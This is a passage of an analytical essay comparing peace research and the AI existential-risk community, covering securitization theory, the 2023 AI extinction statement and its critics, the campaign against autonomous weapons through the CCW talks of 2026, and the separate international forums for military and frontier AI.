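Richardson said that his arms race equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In his model, the rivals keep arming, and there is no point at which one of them wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes an AI arms race in which "several development teams race to build the first AI", and the first to finish wins. Someone who thinks in Richardson's terms looks for limits that both sides could live with for decades, while someone who expects a winner within a few years sees little use in limits that take effect after that.

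Galtung wrote that structural violence is "built into the structure and shows up as unequal power". Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whose classification of risks SIPRI adopted, used "structural risks" for cases where technology "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". One of their examples is the European railway system before 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely. Galtung thought the structure itself already does harm, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned that it pushes somebody towards doing harm. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) comes closer to Galtung. It compares a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which AI slowly erodes economic and political structures until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The erosion still counts as existential because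 of the collapse at the end, whereas a follower of Galtung would call it violence from the start if it cut lives short.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines "existential security" as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low", which makes it a goal to reach and maintain. By contrast, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, rejected the assumption that "the more security, the better", because calling something a security issue tends to put the state in charge of it. When AI companies talk about securing a model, they mostly mean protecting it from theft.

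### "Existential" as a size and as a claim

Writers could mostly avoid these confusions by defining their terms. "Existential" is harder to clarify because the two fields apply it to different kinds of thing. When Bostrom calls a risk existential because it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", the word describes how bad the outcome would be, and its probability is stated separately.

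*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), is an extreme example of this usage. It describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each had an even chance of working when the others had failed, that would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A worldwide ban on research enters this calculation as one probability among four, whereas Wæver's students would focus on the ban itself and ask who would enforce it.

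In securitization theory, an "existential threat" is something that a speaker declares, and the theory is about what the declaration allows the speaker to do, whether or not it is true. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is unusual in distinguishing two meanings of the term. It notes that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they were an existential threat, either in the sense of endangering humanity's future or in the sense of requiring extraordinary measures.

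### How securitization theory works

Securitization theory came out of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Wæver (2022) recalls in *Københavnerskolen* that the Danish parliamentary majority that backed the institute was the same one that had dissenting footnotes added to NATO statements in the 1980s. The majority expected research it could use in the political debates of the day, but the researchers instead produced a project on non-military aspects of European security, and the theory grew from that. When Wæver presented the idea at a doctoral seminar in 1989, the professors told him "Your ideas do not fly", according to the University of Helsinki's *With the theory of securitisation, it is possible to investigate security threats*.

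Wæver had in mind both communist governments in Eastern Europe, which were treating culture and trade as security matters so that they could control them, and peace researchers, who wanted a wider concept of security for much better reasons. Galtung and Jan Øberg, for example, had based theirs on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver objected that this makes almost anything a security problem, so the word loses its content but keeps its associations with defence and the state. The theory was therefore partly an argument against other peace researchers, and many in the field have never used it.

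Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full version in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It has four steps:

1. A securitizing actor, usually a political leader or official, speaks.
2. The actor declares that something valuable, the "referent object", faces a threat to its survival.
3. An audience accepts or rejects this claim.
4. If the audience accepts it, the actor can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, surveillance or war, that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

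The first two steps are only a "securitizing move", and the issue is securitized once the audience agrees. Wæver compares the utterance to betting, promising or naming a ship, where speaking is itself the act. The referent object is often a state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists five sectors where securitization can happen: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

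*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum post by a writer in the AI risk community, gives a good example. Suppose pollution from a coal plant kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile killed five people there, the country would seriously consider bombing the launch site. The death toll alone doesn't explain the difference.

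The audience is the weakest part of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, notes that the 1998 book is vague about how anyone can tell when an audience has accepted a claim. A claim may also have several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement without the public's moral support, and Parliament's agreement was enough for war.

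Wæver says there is no "securitometer" to measure how big a threat is. Forecasters who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe are attempting that kind of measurement. Wæver's account of the theory's origins helps to explain why the two groups misunderstand each other. He writes that American security scholars wanted neutral knowledge of causes and effects because they saw the United States as running the international system. Europeans, who did not run it, wanted room to ask why something had become a security matter. Most AI risk researchers, wherever they live, seek the kind of knowledge the American scholars wanted.

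### One sentence, read twice

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Read as an estimate, this is fairly modest. It implies that extinction from AI is likely enough and bad enough to belong on a list with two other dangers. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

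A Copenhagen School scholar would start with who was speaking. Wæver's early version of the theory was about representatives of the state, and none of the main signatories ran a government, but Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had prestige that most ministers lack. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so some of the signatories were building the technology they warned about. The referent object is humanity, and the threat is extinction. A claim on this scale, which Buzan and Wæver call "macrosecuritization", leaves very little that anyone could weigh against it.

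The audience included governments, and they were plainly listening. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already discussed existential risk with AI companies that month, and he held the Bletchley Park summit in November. But governments did not grant anyone emergency powers because of the sentence.

The sentence doesn't include any measures, and the comparison with nuclear war matters most on that question. The signatories could use the comparison to indicate the scale of the risk, but a securitization scholar also remembers what governments did in the name of nuclear danger, including decades of secrecy and giving one person the authority to launch. "Priority" also has two meanings. An effective altruist ranks priorities to decide where to spend the next pound, while in Wæver's theory a security issue comes before everything else because nothing else will matter if the state, or humanity,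 does not survive.

There is some evidence for each reading. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of politically acceptable ideas, so the organisers did want to change something by speaking. But the changes they named were ordinary. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks asked for guardrails, new institutions and the kind of international cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war. One signatory, Angela Kane, had been the UN's high representative for disarmament and was vice president of the International Institute for Peace in Vienna, so she presumably had measures like arms control in mind rather than martial law.

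The fullest application of the theory to such texts is *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025). They work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, so this is another case of people concerned with catastrophic risk using a theory from peace research. They coded 25 American texts and distinguished threat language from risk language. Threat language involves an enemy, urgency and exceptional measures, while risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions and safety margins.

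Two government documents show the difference clearly. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for 20.3 per cent of the coded passages and "militarization" for 1.6 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentions China 696 times, "regulation" accounted for 3.3 per cent and "militarization" for 10.7 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Venice statement as risk language. They class the 2023 sentence as threat language because it mentions extinction and makes a comparison with nuclear war. The second classification is doubtful, since the sentence uses the word "risk" twice and never uses "threat", names no enemy and proposes no measures. By their own criteria, it could as easily be classed as risk language.

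### The case against existential risk talk

Tom Hobson of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds wrote the best-known criticism of this kind, so it comes partly from inside the field. They were responding to Nathan Sears, a political scientist who had used the Copenhagen theory almost as a set of instructions. Sears argued in *Existential security* (2020) that national security policy could make threats to humanity worse, and that governments should put the survival of humankind at the centre of security policy.

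Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, answer that this is itself a securitizing move. They object that the word "humanity" groups the people who create a danger with those most exposed to it, and that past empires killed a great many people in the name of humanity and civilisation. They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is imminent and then passes, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. Such conditions are everywhere, so emergency measures against them could continue indefinitely. This is a problem for anyone who considers risk language the safe alternative, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that such language can make insecurity feel permanent.

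Their last objection is about scale. Modern security practice developed around states, especially the United States from about 1940. There is no world government to protect humanity, so the strongest states would do it. Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite" would then present its own interests as everyone's.

Hobson and Corry point to Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which considers what would happen if some invention let a single person cause mass destruction. Bostrom concludes that preventing this could require surveillance of nearly everybody and police intervention before any crime is committed. His argument is conditional, and he discusses the dangers of such surveillance. But he had already recommended in 2002 that countries be ready to attack first as a last resort, so Hobson and Corry did not invent the link between existential risk and exceptional measures.

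Hobson and Corry worry that talk of extinction will give governments too much power, but other critics worry that it will keep governments from using the power they have. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies to the tobacco firms that called for "more research" in the 1950s and argues that the industry escapes regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Both effects are possible, but the same sentence is unlikely to have both as its main effect.

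### Replies

The obvious objection to Hobson and Corry is that a threat can be both real and securitized, though they do not deny this and write of catastrophic hazards as things that exist. In *The Morality of Security*, Rita Floyd builds an ethics on this point. Floyd argues that only an objective existential threat can justify an exceptional response, and distinguishes threats that someone intends, threats that people cause unintentionally, and threats with no agent behind them. An AI system that escaped through its developers' carelessness would presumably be the second kind. But applying Floyd's test means judging whether the threat is real, which brings the argument back to the evidence and probabilities that securitization theory set aside.

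Wæver has also softened his position. He still thinks that societies should ideally treat environmental problems as environmental problems, but says that solutions to climate change outside security politics may be running out. Securitizing climate change offers what he calls "dark hope". Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent could make the same argument for securitizing AI.

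Failing to securitize a real danger can also do harm. Sears later studied ten cases in which people presented something as a threat to all humanity, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. According to the summary in *Against Aschenbrenner*, efforts on the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation at least partly succeeded. Efforts failed when great powers did not agree on the danger and each put its own national security first. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just ten cases and many other factors were involved in each.

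Campaigners can also reply that they want the sort of rules that already apply to medicines and aircraft. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider many of these rules normal politics, including the requirement in Biden's order that developers of the largest models report their training and test results. The example is slightly awkward, because the order based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above some level of ability would probably require securitization first. Some proposals are clearly exceptional. Two months before the 2023 statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban.

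### What remains after translation

If the signatories had written "we think this is likely enough to justify testing rules and a treaty", much of the suspicion about their sentence would have had no basis. Different wording would not resolve the rest of the disagreement, some of which is factual. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that AI systems would seek power, and says the case for existential risk should be as strong as the policy interest in it. An alignment researcher can understand that criticism without knowing securitization theory, which has nothing to add to it.

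The question of who decides applies fully to AI. A worldwide limit on frontier AI would need somebody to say which systems are too dangerous, and for now that would mostly be the American and Chinese governments, advised by the companies. Arms control offers a partial answer, since a treaty can set out what inspectors may do, how a state can object and when the powers expire. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) discusses nuclear weapons and links existential security to "common security", the 1980s idea that enemies can be safe only together. Common security at least gives the weaker side a say, though a country with neither nuclear weapons nor frontier AI may still have none.

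People who give a warning also cannot choose what governments do with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares the AI risk community's belief that superintelligence may come soon. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The essay concludes that the United States must win. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

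## Autonomous weapons: cooperation and dispute

The two fields have worked together longest on autonomous weapons, because people who disagree about what "control" or "existential" means can still want the same treaty. Since 2015 the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for limits on these weapons alongside peace researchers, human rights lawyers and veterans of the campaign against landmines. They have spoken at the same United Nations events and issued similar statements. But they have done very little research together, and some in the AI existential risk community have never thought the subject worth working on.

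### Four academics and a coalition

Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009, after reading each other's papers and finding that they shared a worry. They were the physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recall in *Armed military robots* (2013) that since the early 2000s American military plans had included weapons that choose their own targets, and governments had not begun to discuss them.

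ICRAC's mission statement proposed traditional arms control: a ban on machines that decide to kill, limits on the range and weapons of remotely piloted aircraft, and bans on nuclear-armed robots and on robot weapons in space. ICRAC's first concern was that robots might make wars easier to start. The German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker foundation, supported a 2010 workshop in Berlin, where 21 people signed a longer statement. Peace research thus helped pay for this first step and supplied some of the ideas.

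The lawyers came next. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached ICRAC early on, and Human Rights Watch did so in February 2012. That October they met in New York with Pugwash, the Nobel Women's Initiative and a Dutch peace group now called PAX, and agreed to form a coalition. They launched it in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

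The coalition had narrower aims than ICRAC. It sought a treaty against fully autonomous weapons but left out remotely piloted drones, which Altmann also wanted to limit. This was probably wise, since several armies already relied on such drones. But the narrower focus shifted the argument from stability between states to civilians and human dignity, subjects on which human rights lawyers have more to say than most peace researchers.

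Governments took up the subject under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers in advance. After the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had achieved the first part of its aim, getting governments to discuss these weapons.

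For years the campaign had hardly any money, and until 2018 it had no staff of its own. Human Rights Watch employed its coordinator, Mary Wareham. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists $25,000 from the Oak Foundation, $25,000 from the Network for Social Change and €6,500 from Austria, the first government to contribute. Anonymous donors then gave enough through a Swiss foundation to cover the campaign's 2019 budget of about $1.2 million. Most of its money still came through that foundation in 2024–25. The campaign's reports do not name the donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were mainly worried about existential risk.

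### The AI researchers' letter

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter against autonomous weapons. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits the idea to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell had spoken to diplomats at the CCW that April. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff among the signatories. Jaan Tallinn, whom Fortune (2015) identified as a co-founder of the institute, also signed.

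In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI researchers adopted nearly all of the arms controllers' case and added their authority to it. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once one major power builds them the others will follow, and the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for warlords and terrorists. They also admitted to an interest of their own, since they did not want weapons to "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI. The letter did not mention machines escaping human control, though many of the signatories feared it. It asked for a ban on weapons "beyond meaningful human control", using Article 36's phrase.

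That authority was useful because diplomats disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that some participants at the April talks thought existing systems counted as autonomous, while Britain argued that such weapons "do not and may never" exist (CNAS 2015). Thousands of signatures made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction, but they could not settle how to define an autonomous weapon.

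AI researchers could also put pressure on each other. In 2018 Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), the university promised in less than a week not to work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The same year, after protests by its staff, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, which suggests that campaigners should not count on a company's support once it no longer has commercial reasons to give it.

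### "Slaughterbots"

The CCW's first formal expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in 2017, almost did not take place. Its president postponed and then cancelled it because governments had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. The campaign appealed to Brazil, the money arrived, and 86 countries met in Geneva in November.

On the first day Russell showed "Slaughterbots", a film of just under eight minutes, at the campaign's side event. In the film, armed forces develop palm-sized drones that can recognise a face, fly up to it and set off an explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones and use them for mass killings. The Future of Life Institute produced the film with Russell, whose centre at Berkeley, CHAI, works on AI safety. CHAI's announcement, *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), describes the film as a warning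 about assassinations and terrorist attacks.

*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records that Denise Garcia presented a list of frequently asked questions prepared by ICRAC at the event. PAX brought two reports, one on the trend towards autonomy in weapons and one on the positions of European states, and Article 36 brought a note on how to judge human control when a state reviews a new weapon. Wareham credits the film with "a slew of media coverage". In the official sessions, a DeepMind employee told governments that the company supported a ban. An expert from SIPRI sat on another panel, and Germany had set up a scientific panel to advise the talks. Peace research institutes therefore took part mostly as advisers to governments, not as members of the campaign.

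The best-known critic of the film was Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former soldier who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. CNAS (2017) quotes his verdict that the film was "very much science fiction". Scharre accepted that the technology existed but disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) reproduces:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
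- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He called these "questionable, at best" or "completely fanciful". He also pointed out that terrorists can already build a crude version from commercially available parts, something no treaty between governments would prevent.

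Russell replied in the same magazine, together with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. His main answer is that a treaty can target mass production. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he guessed that a team could take a few months to build a single drone that finds a particular person indoors, and that a crash programme could mass-produce armed ones in under two years. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that no treaty can stop someone from making a handful. But killing thousands of people takes thousands of drones, and making that many takes factories, which inspectors can look for, much as they do under the treaty on chemical weapons. If mass production stayed legal, Russell argued, swarms would become as easy to get as assault rifles, but one person could use a thousand drones at once.

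This answers the point about home-made drones well but does less to show that governments would want such a weapon or fail to guard it. In his final reply, excerpted in CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, and that the reasons have as much to do with "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react" as with engineering.

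The war in Ukraine has since tested some of this. Both sides mass-produce small armed drones, as the film predicted, but they use them as ordinary weapons, and people still steer most of them. Defences include nets, interceptors and, above all, radio jamming. Jamming is also a reason to make drones autonomous, because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link. So far, no terrorist group has done anything like the massacre in the film.

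### What the diplomats are negotiating

Most proposals since about 2021 have followed a two-tier plan, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Supporters disagree about which weapons to ban.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a fairly broad ban, covering autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict or explain, and all autonomous weapons aimed at people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons, but only against certain kinds of target, for a limited time, in a limited area, away from civilians, and with a person able to step in. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries proposed a two-tier approach with a much narrower ban, covering only weapons that work completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few generals want such weapons, so this ban would restrict them little.

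A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea would be legal under either version. A drone that circles over a city all day looking for men with rifles would be illegal under the Red Cross's version, but might be legal under the European one if a commander had set its area and hours.

The second tier depends on how much a person has to do. The expert group's drafts required "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Each part of that phrase settles, or at least postpones, an argument. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats have long resisted the word "control". An officer can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and be unable to stop it afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene. The drafters used both words. They added "context-appropriate" because the ship's gun has seconds to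 react and endangers few civilians, while the drone has much more time and endangers many. One fixed standard would either forbid the gun or permit the drone. But under the flexible standard, each army would largely decide for itself what its context requires.

Opponents of a treaty reply that the laws of war already oblige attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. Supporters answer that those laws assume a person who makes the distinction and can go on trial for getting it wrong.

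### Vienna, New York and Geneva

The CCW works by consensus, so any government can block a decision. By 2023 Austria and its allies had grown tired of this and taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though they are not binding. The first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 58 states replied, and 47 of them supported some kind of ban or regulation. A second won 166 votes in December 2024 and set up talks in New York in May 2025, where Asaro spoke for ICRAC about ethics. A third passed in 2025 by a similar margin, but the United States, which had voted for the first two, voted against it.

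Austria also held a conference in Vienna in April 2024, titled "Humanity at the Crossroads". With 144 states and more than 1,000 participants, it was the largest meeting on the subject outside the UN. The Austrian government handled the diplomacy, while the campaign lobbied states to attend and ran a forum beforehand. Tallinn, one of the main donors to work on existential risk, gave a keynote speech in which he talked about ordinary errors, the subject the diplomats had come to discuss. Reuters quoted his examples of AI choosing the wrong target, including a camera that mistook a referee's bald head for a football and self-driving cars that had killed pedestrians.

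The CCW's review conference of November 2026 was supposed to lead to negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for another resolution in New York. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Red Cross told delegates that they "must act now" (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

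*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the last night. On Friday afternoon, the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. This became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

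Governments therefore agreed to work out an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it will bind anyone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, treats the result as a defeat. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Both views are fair, because Russia and the United States have accepted that there should be a text, but either can veto its contents.

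Tegmark complained of an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The head of Stop Killer Robots said that delay put civilians at risk. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and, like Altmann, one of ICRAC's three vice-chairs, called the outcome a "damp squib". They had by then campaigned together for eleven years, and a reader could not easily guess from their statements which field each of them came from.

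The two communities may disagree next over whether to seek a treaty outside the CCW, as willing governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties have helped make the weapons disreputable, even among some countries that never joined, which is a strong reason to try again for anyone whose aim is to protect civilians. The approach is less useful to someone who mainly fears a race between the great powers in military AI, since those countries are the most likely to stay out.

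### A distraction from extinction?

Many people in the AI existential risk community doubted that they should be involved in the issue of autonomous weapons at all. In November 2020 Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, tried to persuade them that they should in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that he had often met this scepticism but had rarely seen anyone write it down.

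Aguirre gave three reasons to care. Cheap swarms that kill people could become weapons of mass destruction. Autonomous weapons could make war between great powers more likely, because machines react faster than leaders can think and because a government risks less when it sends no soldiers. Making rules for these weapons would also be practice for making rules for much more powerful AI, because the same governments, companies and scientists would have to learn to set limits, and failing at the easier case would be a bad sign for the harder one. Emilia Javorsky, who led the institute's work on the subject, similarly argued on a podcast that these weapons should matter to everybody who wants AI to turn out well.

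The obvious objection to working on autonomous weapons is that extra researchers and funding might do more good in alignment. Even a weapon that kills thousands does not threaten the species, and human rights groups were already working on the issue. Campaigning against these weapons could also antagonise defence ministries, whose help the community might need later if it wants governments to restrain frontier AI.

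Others thought the weapons might save lives. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who debated Sharkey at the CCW in 2014, argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and could be built to hold its fire when in doubt, so it might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. In *On AI Weapons*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kyle Bogosian concluded that the weapons were somewhat more likely to do good than harm, and that working against them was not justified.

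The 2015 letter had mentioned this trade-off. Total deaths are the number of wars multiplied by the average deaths in each. If autonomous weapons made the average war 30 per cent less deadly, total deaths would still rise once wars became more than about 1.43 times (1/0.7) as frequent. Nobody has a good estimate of how much these weapons would change either the deadliness or the frequency of war. The average also hides the possibility that matters most to both fields, which is that one additional war between nuclear powers could kill more people than were spared in smaller wars.

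Peace researchers had already done some of the work needed to support Aguirre's second reason. In 2017, Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer described in the journal *Survival* how two swarms at close range might react to each other within seconds and start a fight that neither government had ordered, much as trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes. Their article would have been a natural starting point for collaboration between the two fields.

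As a rehearsal for governing frontier AI, the talks on autonomous weapons have so far been discouraging. Thirteen years after governments put the subject on the CCW's agenda, they have agreed only to draft a text. But the comparison is limited, because dozens of countries can make armed drones in ordinary-looking factories and want them for wars they are fighting now, while only a few companies train frontier AI, and they need huge data centres. A first agreement on frontier AI would also depend mainly on the United States and China, so Russia could not block it by objecting to the wording.

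### Why there was so little joint research

There were exceptions. Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme, which the institute calls the first academic one in AI safety. It supported Asaro of ICRAC and the political scientist Heather Roff, who studied meaningful human control. Roff then wrote a briefing paper with Moyes of Article 36 for the 2016 CCW meeting. AI safety funding had paid for work that diplomats could use, but this funding did not grow into a lasting programme, and none of the people involved worked at a peace research institute.

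The main reason is probably that the campaign did not need joint research. It needed a legal argument, credible experts, publicity and a little money, and people who already had these could supply them separately. Russell could show a film without learning the law of armed conflict, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch did not have to know how a neural network learns, and signing an open letter took very little time. Because everyone wanted a treaty, they also had no reason to compare their motives, although someone who objects to machines killing people would want different things from it than someone who fears an AI arms race.

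The contact also involved very few people. From the AI risk community, they were mostly Russell and a handful of staff and founders at a single institute. The laboratories that do technical alignment research took little part, apart from some employees' signatures. Among peace researchers, Altmann and Garcia were active in ICRAC, but SIPRI, PRIF and IFSH never sat on the campaign's steering committee. Their reasons may have been practical. In 2017 Germany was arguing that a ban was premature, and an institute that advises a government, and is often funded by it, might hesitate to join a campaign against its policy.

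Until recently the two fields' technical questions had little in common either. The weapons of 2015 ran on narrow software that recognised a radar signal or the outline of a tank, while alignment researchers were thinking about general agents with their own goals. One question put to Scharre on the institute's alignment podcast was whether regulating these weapons mattered for long-term alignment at all.

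Peace researchers and alignment researchers now ask much more similar questions about autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects requires a way to identify them. If a manufacturer states that a drone will attack only vehicles, an inspector would want to know how it behaves in fog or in a town unlike any in its training data, and whether last week's update changed that behavior. Alignment researchers spend much of their time on ways to find out what a trained system will do outside its tests, and arms control specialists know how much of a weapon a government will let a foreigner see. ICRAC has started a series of working papers with a preliminary sketch of how to verify human control by technical means, a problem neither group can solve alone.

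## Separate forums for military AI and frontier AI

Arms control specialists and alignment researchers could help each other predict how a weapon will behave, but they rarely go to the same meetings. Governments discuss military AI and frontier AI in separate forums, most of which have mandates that exclude the other subject. Researchers who advise diplomats on weapons spend a lot of time in Geneva, while those who test language models are more likely to go to an AI summit or to the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels.

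### Who may discuss what

| Forum | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits on military AI (The Hague 2023, Seoul 2024, A Coruña 2026) | Responsible use of AI by armed forces | Civilian AI | Foreign and defence ministries, companies, academics, civil society |
| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, Delhi 2026) | At first the safety of frontier AI, later mostly its benefits | Military AI, apart from a separate declaration in Paris | Leaders, technology ministries, AI companies, AI safety groups |
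| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems and models on the EU market | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | EU institutions and member states, with advice from companies and experts |
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Digital cooperation, including AI | Military uses | All UN members |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI (appointed 2026) | Evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI | Military uses | 40 experts from all regions |
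| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (launched 2025) | Cooperation, safety, access for poorer countries | Military uses | UN members, companies, civil society |
| UN General Assembly talks on military AI (since 2024) | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | Civilian AI | All UN members, with companies and academics at some sessions |
| UN Security Council debates (2023, 2024, 2025) | Any threat to international peace | Nothing, but the debates produced no decisions | Council members, other states and invited speakers |

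Even military AI has two tracks at the UN, because autonomous weapons are discussed mainly in the CCW talks. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to the "political limitations or priorities" of the institutions that host these discussions.

The EU's limits exist because its treaties leave national security to the member states, which did not want Brussels to regulate their armies. At the UN, governments agree more easily when only civilian AI is discussed. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's latest yearbook, reports that the General Assembly adopted the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. In December it passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both against. If the panel's mandate had included weapons,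 some of the governments that voted against the resolution would probably have opposed the panel too. But leaving weapons out did not secure US support for long. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September, after telling the Security Council that global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

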